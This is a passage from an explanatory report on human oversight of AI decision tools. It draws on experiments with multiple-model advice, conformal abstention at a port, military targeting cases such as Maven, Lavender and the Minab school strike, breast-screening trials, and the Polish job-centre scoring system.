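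The interval is wide, so the real benefit could be small. The treatment group received both cues, so the trial cannot show whether the traffic light helped, the benchmark figure helped, or physicians needed both. Hospitals may also see less benefit than the trial found, because the researchers planted the errors and the three checking models had no particular reason to share them. The models might give a green light to a mistake that ChatGPT made by itself if they would make it too.

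People may also take agreement between models as stronger evidence than it is. In an online experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), *More Isn't Always Better*, 348 people predicted from short profiles whether someone had a high income, would reoffend or would want a second date. They gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five simple AI models, each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Three AIs led to more accurate answers than one in the income and dating tasks, but five gave no significant improvement over one in any task.

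The table shows how often people who started with the right answer kept it when most of a three-AI panel was wrong:

| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones. But when a unanimous panel was wrong, most people gave up a correct answer. In the reoffending task with five AIs, a single dissenter reduced the share of people who switched to the majority's answer from 67% to 38%. A three-to-two split produced no significant gain in accuracy on any task, and people became less confident. An organisation that shows its staff several models' answers should therefore show them where the models disagree and tell them how often the models are wrong together.

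### When the system declines to answer

A system can also abstain when its confidence is too low, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. The cut-off is hard to choose because a model's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, sets the cut-off using past cases with known answers.

Suppose the port's software gives each container a danger score from 0 to 100. The port takes 19 dangerous and 19 harmless containers that are typical of its traffic and looks up their scores. The second-lowest score among the dangerous ones is 30, and the second-highest among the harmless ones is 60. The port then uses this rule:

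| Score | What the container could be | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | Harmless | Release |
| 30 to 60 | Either | Abstain and send to an inspector |
| Above 60 | Dangerous | Refuse |

If the next dangerous container comes from the same traffic as the 19 earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all are ranked by score. Under the rule, the port releases it by mistake only if it ranks in one of the two lowest places, which has a chance of 2 in 20, or 10%. By the same argument, the port refuses a harmless container by mistake at most 10% of the time. These guarantees hold however bad the software is, because worse software leads to more abstentions.

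The 10% is an average over all the samples of 19 containers that the port might have drawn. With so small a sample, there is about an 8% chance that the true miss rate is above 20%. A larger sample would make this less likely. The guarantee also does not mean that 90% of refusals are right. If the port refused 10% of the harmless containers, it would wrongly refuse 995 a day, when only 50 containers a day are dangerous.

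The port needs a separate error limit for dangerous containers, because it could keep a promise to be right about 99% of all containers by releasing every one.

The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the old ones could equally well have come in any order. This assumption fails if smugglers start packing their goods so that every dangerous container scores about 20, and the port will then release all of those containers. Updating the sample helps with gradual changes but may come too late for a sudden one.

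The guarantee also fails if the sample is biased. If the port takes its 19 dangerous containers only from those the software has flagged, it leaves out the low-scoring ones and sets the cut-off too high. The port could get a fair sample by opening 300 containers a day at random. It would find 19 dangerous ones in about two weeks, but its inspectors would have little time for flagged containers during that time.

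Abstention also uses up review capacity. If 2,000 containers a day score between 30 and 60 and the inspectors can open only 300, the port still has to decide what to do with the other 1,700. If it releases them unopened, the 10% limit on missed dangerous containers no longer holds.

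## What has happened in military targeting?

Like the software at the port, software that helps armed forces choose targets raises false alarms and misses real targets. But a false alarm in targeting can kill civilians, which nobody can undo, and the attacker may never learn of the mistake.

### From sensor to strike

A targeting support system turns data from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted calls into proposed targets. The best known is the US military's Maven Smart System. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) traces it to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained software to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google withdrew from the programme in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir replaced it. Palantir's system combines the feeds on one screen, where soldiers can also plan attacks.

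Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, from an organisation that tracks civilian harm in war, follows an invented case through a system of this kind:

1. Software that scans satellite images flags unmarked trucks at a disused community centre.
2. A phone enters the area and sends a text message, which the system intercepts and translates as "launching soon". The duty translator is unavailable, so nobody checks the translation.
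3. The system matches the phone to a man and gives him a risk score of 7 out of 10, the lowest score that it treats as an enemy fighter.
4. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. He skips some of it and confirms the score, and commanders send a drone.
5. The drone's software recognises crates and "military-aged males", and the analyst recommends a strike.

People approve several of these steps, but each person relies on the output of an earlier step. The analyst can't read the original message, and the commanders see a report that the system generated after he confirmed the score. Suppose four automated steps come before the final approval, and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All four will be right in about 81% of cases, and the person approving the strike can't easily tell which cases those are. Airwars invented the story to illustrate how mistakes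 can happen, so it isn't evidence of their frequency.

### The case for faster targeting

The military case for fast analysis is strongest for targets that move. A crew can fire a missile from a truck and drive away within minutes. If it takes an hour to find the truck, confirm what it is and choose a weapon, the crew can fire again. Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Georgetown University researchers who studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that needed some 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

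Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that defence secretary Pete Hegseth named "targeting cycles" among AI's advantages when he testified to senators. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats the spread of autonomous weapons as an urgent policy problem, but accepts that there is a serious case for them because a force that decides faster than its enemy can gain a tactical advantage.

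In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued on humanitarian grounds that software could make commanders more aware of civilians and civilian buildings, predict the effects of a strike better, and guide weapons more accurately. It also argued that robots could reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence, since commanders can take longer to identify a threat when no soldier is in danger.

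These benefits are plausible, but they depend on accurate software and on commanders using some of the time saved to check its output. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The system has probably improved since then. These figures measure how well it identifies objects in images, not what share of strikes hit the wrong target.

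### Patriot missiles in 2003

Automated targeting killed people by mistake long before Maven. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile because of how it was flying. A British inquiry found that the aircraft's identification system had probably failed, so the battery got no reply when it checked whether the aircraft was friendly. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry thought that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

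In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot batteries had worked largely automatically and that the army had trained their operators to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks planners expected, but during the invasion coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and the Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised about 41 false alarms and at most nine correct alarms.

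### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine published an investigation of Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said the software scored people on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding that about 90% were militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

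The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The magazine's account relies on anonymous sources, and outsiders can't inspect the system or the orders, so it is unclear how common 20-second approvals were.

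If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants. A check that only confirmed the target's sex would not have caught any of the men wrongly marked as militants. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the whole list in 26 eight-hour days.

The true error rate may also have been higher than 10%. One officer said the number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold. Lowering the threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker, and a larger share of them will be civilians, so a sample taken at one threshold does not give the error rate at another.

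Accepting a 10% error rate also implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. By the same reasoning as at the port, attacking everyone on the list does less harm than attacking nobody only if killing a wrongly marked person is less than nine times as bad as leaving a militant alive. This comparison leaves out bystanders, and the officers said that the army allowed a strike on a junior militant even if it expected the strike to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians.

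### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven system helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. The system included Anthropic's model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, insisted that humans gave the approval, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

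A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each target also depends on how many people review them in parallel. Fifty people at a time, working around the clock, could have spent 72 minutes on each target (50 × 24 hours / 1,000). With eight-hour shifts, that would take 150 people. Planners can also review many targets in the months before a war. However, rejected targets take time to review too. If the reviewers had rejected half of the proposals, they would have had 2,000 to review and only 36 minutes for each.

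The strike rate alone cannot show whether the reviews were careful. Investigators would also need to know how many people reviewed targets, when they started, what evidence they saw and how many proposals they turned down.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, while The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated it sometime between 2013 and 2016.

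President Trump said on 7 March that Iran had hit the school, but gave no evidence. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, ProPublica reports. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks, according to Just Security. Within a week, the military's own first reviews also indicated that the United States was responsible, Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. This evidence leaves little doubt that the United States hit the school.

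The reasons for the Minab school strike are less certain, because they come mostly from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished investigation. Bloomberg reported their account in September, and *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises it. They said US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown a playground and sports markings for years, and some analysts had noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, likewise describes a missed note from an analyst and systems that did not exchange data.

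Cohen's sources said that senior commanders, rushing to provide targets at the start of the war, bypassed alerts about outdated intelligence for "expediency". The alerts were in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

These accounts differ on some points. In March one source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another source mentioned an arms depot nearby and did not know whether the United States had confused the two sites.

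Officials have also given different accounts of AI's part in the strike. Semafor's sources blamed people, and officials cited by Just Security thought it unlikely that the error had started with an AI system. Bloomberg's sources later listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and compressed timelines. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's version of the Bloomberg story, adds staffing cuts and a much reduced civilian-protection office to the list.

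These accounts could all be true. Some people may have failed to update the record, and others may then have trusted the target because it appeared in a modern system. None of the accounts shows that Maven proposed the school as a target or that its software malfunctioned. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

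The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings, but Newsweek reported that it had not done so by 26 November. An officer from outside Central Command had reportedly submitted a first version of the investigation in April. In July, members of Congress called for the release of the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month Trump said he did not think there could be a "conclusive report".

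Cohen's sources also said that commanders had not ordered the usual detailed intelligence review, and that only a few officers could see what the investigators had learned in interviews. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review. Even so, the delay could be dangerous, because other records in the same database might have been just as old and American forces were still striking Iran.

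The school had stood on the same spot for years, so the attackers would have lost little by rechecking it. Suppose the platform had warned about 100 of the first day's 1,000 targets, and an analyst needed two hours to compare each record with recent images. Twenty-five analysts could have checked all 100 in one eight-hour shift while the other 900 strikes went ahead.

### Somalia before and after Maven

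A single disaster can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous overall. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

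| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to the higher toll per strike. The higher toll is weak evidence that strikes generally became deadlier for civilians, because one or two very bad strikes could account for it. The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from about 9 in 64 to about 31 in 153, could also easily be due to chance.

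The larger number of strikes is harder to dismiss, and Maven was meant to find more targets faster, but the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". Under the earlier rules, officials had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Brian Castner told Democracy Now! that the change had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

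Another problem is that the new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules. It would be more informative to compare those nine months with the two years that followed, since the looser rules applied throughout. It would be better still to compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

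Counting the dead is difficult too. The two new minimum figures add up to 104, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only reports that Airwars rated as fair or that US forces had confirmed. The new figures therefore probably include less certain reports. US forces had confirmed only five civilian deaths.

The Somalia figures therefore don't establish that Maven killed more civilians. Shabibi points out that they also don't support the claim that it protected them. Bot Mutiny reports that a Palantir spokesperson responded by calling the technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war, and mentions no figures to support this.

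### Approval without control

Officials often answer concerns about AI targeting by saying that a person approves each strike. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Republican congressman Rob Wittman was confident that this happened in Iran. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that such approval may not be enough to give people control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). They appear to have spoken at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

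A 2019 strike in Syria illustrates the witnesses' concern. Shabibi writes that while US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

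The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander needed to know who was in it, and the detection could not show that. He had the authority to refuse the strike but, if the survivor's account is correct, not the information to see why he should. In Minab, by contrast, officials apparently had the authority and a warning, and went ahead anyway. The witnesses' point does not depend on the experiments on automation bias, because even a sceptical officer can't correct a mistake without the time or evidence to find it.

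### Software, data or pace?

One way to divide the blame is to consider which change would have prevented each error. The Patriot mistook the Tornado for a missile, so better software would probably have saved the aircraft. A working identification signal or a short wait might also have saved it.

If the reports on Lavender are accurate, its software made many mistakes, and the army, knowing roughly how many, chose to attack anyway and to spend only seconds on each check. More accurate scores would have reduced the harm without improving the checks.

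The evidence so far suggests that the error in Minab came mainly from outdated data, and secondarily from the pace and organisation of the work. An up-to-date record would very likely have kept the school off the target list. People inside the military had the right information, but it did not reach the main database, and commanders in a hurry bypassed the warnings about old records. AI may have made things worse. Lawfare argues that it lets bad data produce bad results at unprecedented speed and scale. An analyst who spent hours preparing a target by hand might have looked at a recent image and noticed the playground.

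One possible remedy is a program that compares every target record with the latest satellite image and flags any that no longer match. In Minab, such an alert would have helped only if someone had to resolve it before the strike could go ahead, because the platform had already flagged the intelligence as old.

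## Which oversight practices work, and at what cost in time?

Before the Minab strike, the targeting platform reportedly displayed warnings that some of its intelligence was out of date, and commanders went ahead anyway. Following up the warnings would have taken hours at most, but nobody was required to do it. Organisations can add checks before they start using a system, while it runs, and after each decision. Each kind misses some errors, and most take time from people who have little of it.

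### Limits before use

An organisation can decide in advance which tasks, conditions and stakes a system may handle. The port might at first rely on its software only for dry cargo, and have inspectors decide for themselves which refrigerated containers to open. To test whether it could use the software for refrigerated containers too, staff could hide 100 dummy weapons in them over a few weeks. If the software flagged 90, the port could be fairly confident that the software catches more than 80% of weapons hidden that way. The port should also write down what would make it narrow the limits again, such as a new type of scanner.

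Software can do some narrow tasks without a human check. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is diabetic damage to the back of the eye. In 900 people with diabetes, the system detected 87.2% of those with retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. These results met targets set before the trial, and no specialist reviewed the images at the clinic. They don't show how well the system would detect other eye diseases.

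Setting limits takes work before use but hardly delays individual decisions. The evidence for this practice comes mostly from systems that failed outside the conditions their designers expected, as the Patriot batteries did in skies full of friendly aircraft. A limit that exists only in a manual is easy to ignore when people are busy. The EDPS therefore recommends building safeguards into the system itself, so that it halts or changes its behaviour in conditions it can't handle. In the Chinese ship case, the reporting software could have blocked the release of a chatbot's conclusion as a standard intelligence report until an analyst entered the supporting intercepts.

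### Sending the riskiest cases to more people

Most checks take up reviewers' time, but routing cases by risk can save some of it. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

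*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations in the AI group had a single reading by a radiologist. If the other 10% had two, the average is 1.1 readings per examination, 45% fewer than if every examination had two. The trial measured a reduction of 44.2%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026, including the interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They are the closest count a screening programme has of the cancers it missed.

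| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which it described as "fewer missed cancer cases". The difference could easily be due to chance, because the ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything up to 1.20 as no worse, so the upper end of the interval fell narrowly within their limit. The trial gives good evidence that radiologists could do far less reading without missing many more cancers, and weaker evidence that they missed fewer.

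The benefit of finding more cancers is also uncertain. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some may never have caused harm. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated for harmless cancers.

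The trial also removed the second reader from low-risk examinations at the same time as it gave radiologists the AI's marks and scores. Removing a reader saves time but cannot by itself find more cancers, so the additional cancers were probably found because of the AI's marks, or because radiologists looked harder at examinations with high scores.

Other studies found similar time savings. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled earlier research and concluded that this kind of routing consistently halves radiologists' workload without finding fewer cancers. But the saving depends heavily on how a hospital uses the AI. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, radiologists who used AI as an additional reader found more cancers, but their workload rose by 6% and the rate at which they called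 women back rose by 11.3%. The researchers then modelled using the same AI to decide which examinations needed only one human reader. One version would have saved 44% of the work but missed one cancer that two radiologists had found. A more cautious version would have saved 37% and missed none of those cancers.

Routing fails when the software gives a dangerous case a low score, because that case then gets less attention than before. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the same product on past mammograms. The version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the other cancers would have had only one reader. The update helped here, but a hospital would have to test each new version to know whether it was an improvement.

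Mammography also suits routing unusually well because tumours do not adapt to get the scores that lead to a single reading. Routing may work less well for container inspections, where smugglers might learn which containers inspectors tend to leave shut.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who sees the system's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and then notices the facts that fit it. To prevent this, an organisation can require reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the system's.

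Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. These obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong advice, though many still followed it. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

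Those ratings matter because staff who dislike a step can get round it by typing in any answer and waiting for the machine's. The practice also requires people to decide every case themselves, which removes most of the speed the organisation bought the system for. In the alien-prescription experiment, it added 14 seconds to a puzzle when people were under time pressure. At the port, nobody could form a view on 10,000 containers a day. The practice makes more sense for a few important judgements. If the analyst in the ship case had read the intercepts and written down a conclusion before asking the chatbot, she would have done the check that was missing.

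### A second person

Organisations have long asked two people to approve large payments or read the same scan, because a second person may notice what the first one missed. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes how most organised European breast screening programmes do this. Two radiologists assess each mammogram, and if they disagree or both suspect cancer, the case usually goes to a further discussion for a decision. This improves accuracy and limits the number of women called back, but it takes a lot of radiologists' time.

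Two readers still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% between 2011 and 2016 in Germany's programme, which used double reading. Some of the missed cancers may have been invisible at the time, and others hard for any radiologist to see. A second reader adds little where both tend to make the same mistake, and the same is true of two language models.

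The second person adds even less if she knows that a colleague has already approved the case. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study that the same paper describes, the radiologists couldn't see the AI's result. Any case the AI scored above a set level went to the group discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Three independent readings gave better results than the usual two.

Roy and colleagues warn that replacing the second radiologist with software may only move the work to the discussion stage. Suppose a clinic does this for 1,000 mammograms and saves 1,000 readings. If the software's disagreements with the remaining radiologist send 100 more cases to discussion, and two radiologists each spend five times as long on those as on an ordinary reading, the extra discussion takes up all the time saved.

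### Planted tests

Managers can check whether reviewers are paying attention by slipping in cases with known answers. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Soon after the screener accepts or flags the bag, the computer shows the screener that the threat was a test.

The tests also make threats less rare, which may help people find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers who searched images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Someone reviewing a very accurate AI's work is in a similar position, because she rarely sees a mistake. Planting wrong recommendations would give her more practice at finding them and her employer an estimate of how many she catches.

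Hiding dummies takes little time. If the port hid them in 3 of the 300 containers that inspectors open each day, it would use 1% of their capacity and get about 90 results a month, enough to notice a large fall in the whole team's performance. But with 30 inspectors, each would get only about three results a month, so it would take a year or more to identify who needed help.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, and a good score shows performance only on the kinds of threat the testers thought to include. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the screeners worked with planted images every day. Planted errors can also be dangerous if they go uncorrected, so a hospital that shows a doctor a false recommendation must correct it before she treats the patient.

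### Automatic stops

Some failures cause most of their damage before people understand them. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, was using new software that its engineers had installed on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders set off old code that kept buying and selling after it should have stopped. Knight sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

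The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US share-trading regulator, found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares ended up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. When engineers tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them. A program that blocked further orders once the account passed its limit would have acted within moments, without anyone having to find the cause.

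Stock exchanges use automatic stops for the whole market. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A halt gives people time to check their information, but expecting one can also change what they do. China introduced similar rules in January 2016, with a pause at 5% and a full stop at 7%. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading was halted. The regulator then suspended the rules.

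An organisation must also decide what happens after a stop. The port could set an alarm for any day with fewer than 499 flags. If smugglers found a way of packing that the software never flagged, the alarm would go off about every other day. With steady traffic, it would also go off on about one normal day in 50. If the port responded by switching off the software and releasing every container, it would save 498 units a day after a real failure, because the software would have been refusing only harmless containers. After a false alarm, however, it would lose an extra 3,957 units. The port should therefore respond to an alarm by sending inspectors to open unflagged containers, and leave the software running. Automatic shutdown works best where doing nothing is fairly safe, as it would have been for Knight.

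### Checks after the decision

Random audits can reveal mistakes that no alert or reviewer noticed, though a small sample can easily miss rare ones. Opening 30 unflagged containers a day would use a tenth of the port's inspection capacity. The interval cancers in MASAI similarly showed what had happened to women whom screening had cleared, but collecting the data took two years. Auditors, like reviewers, should make their own judgement before they see the original one.

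Organisations can also tell reviewers how their cases turned out. The evidence that this helps people judge when to trust AI is promising but indirect. Giving the feedback takes only minutes per case once the outcome is known, but a radiologist may wait two years to learn that she missed a cancer. The feedback may also mislead her if it covers only the women she called back for more tests.

Good records make all these checks easier. For each case, the system can automatically save its version, the evidence it used, its output and what the reviewer did. With this record, officials could have traced the claim about the Chinese ship back to the manifest and the intercepts in minutes. But Sterz and colleagues warn that if staff must file a report whenever they overrule a system, they may accept an answer they think is wrong because they can't easily justify rejecting it. An employer could reduce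 this pressure by instead asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the system.

An appeal lets the person affected supply facts that neither the software nor the reviewer had, such as a Robodebt victim's payslips. However, appeals take hours of staff time and usually begin after the harm. Green (2021) objects in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that they put the burden on people who may not know they can appeal or have the means to. Appeals also reveal only errors that someone has reason to contest. At the port, the owners of the 498 wrongly refused containers might complain, but nobody would complain about the five dangerous ones that got through.

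Appeals work badly when one fault affects thousands of people at once. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades, and it lowered about 40% of them, according to the EDPS. The government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days of publishing the main results, because it could not sensibly settle so many cases one at a time.

### What a reviewer needs

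Most of these practices depend on a person who can act usefully on what she sees. Sterz and colleagues argue that human oversight is effective only if that person meets four conditions. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs to do that.

The first is causal power, the power to intervene. A factory worker beside a robot may need a stop button, while someone checking university applications may only need to be able to disregard a score. People lack this power if the button doesn't work or managers always ignore their objections.

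Second, the person needs access to enough information to recognise a risk and choose a response, though she doesn't have to understand everything about the system. Time pressure can keep her from getting that information. In extreme cases it also keeps her from acting, because the chance to intervene passes before she can press the button.

Third, she must be free to overrule the system. Sterz and colleagues call this condition self-control and define it broadly as the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or whose job is too dull for anyone to keep paying attention, does not meet it. The EDPS describes the condition as agency and puts more weight on pressure from employers. It argues that staff can exercise agency only if they do not fear consequences for overruling the system.

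Finally, she needs fitting intentions: she must want to reduce the risk and take other people's interests into account. A recruiter who must both find the strongest candidates and make sure the software treats everyone fairly may have to choose between the two. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that employers can encourage good intentions by making the work satisfying and showing people that it matters, although this won't stop someone who means harm.

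Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If an employer gives a reviewer no real power, information or freedom, it should not blame her when the system causes harm. Reviewers seem to see it similarly. In an experiment with a simulated drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the drone's crash than those who had one.

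The four conditions help explain why oversight failed but are less useful for predicting whether it will work. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, since that depends on the job. An organisation could provide all four and still have reviewers who catch few errors, so it would have to measure separately how many they catch.

### Sorting job seekers in Poland

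In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, and each person's group determined what help they could apply for. About a third went into the group with the worst prospects, and most of them were offered almost nothing. The software used simple scoring rules, not AI, and based its result on the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. The counsellor could then accept the result or change it.

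Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58% of the results. Counsellors were formally allowed to intervene, and 49.3% had done so at least once, but the EDPS reports that managers in some offices discouraged or even prohibited changes.

Counsellors also lacked information. Each was responsible for 234 people on average in 2014, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. The list of reasons someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, and some counsellors entered "too much competition" for people with no address.

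Counsellors also had little freedom to overrule the software. They had to type a justification to change a result but not to accept one, and an on-screen message reminded them that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

Counsellors' incentives could also conflict with helping the people who needed it most. Job centres with better results received extra money, some of which could go to staff bonuses, so counsellors had a reason to favour people who would find work easily. Training materials encouraged them to suspect that unemployed people might give false answers to get more help.

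Counsellors could change the result without overruling the software, because they decided how to ask the questions and which answers to enter. One strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest group whatever the scoring suggested. The records might then show that the counsellor agreed with the software, when she had chosen the result first. An inspector who relied on the 0.58% override rate would have missed this influence.

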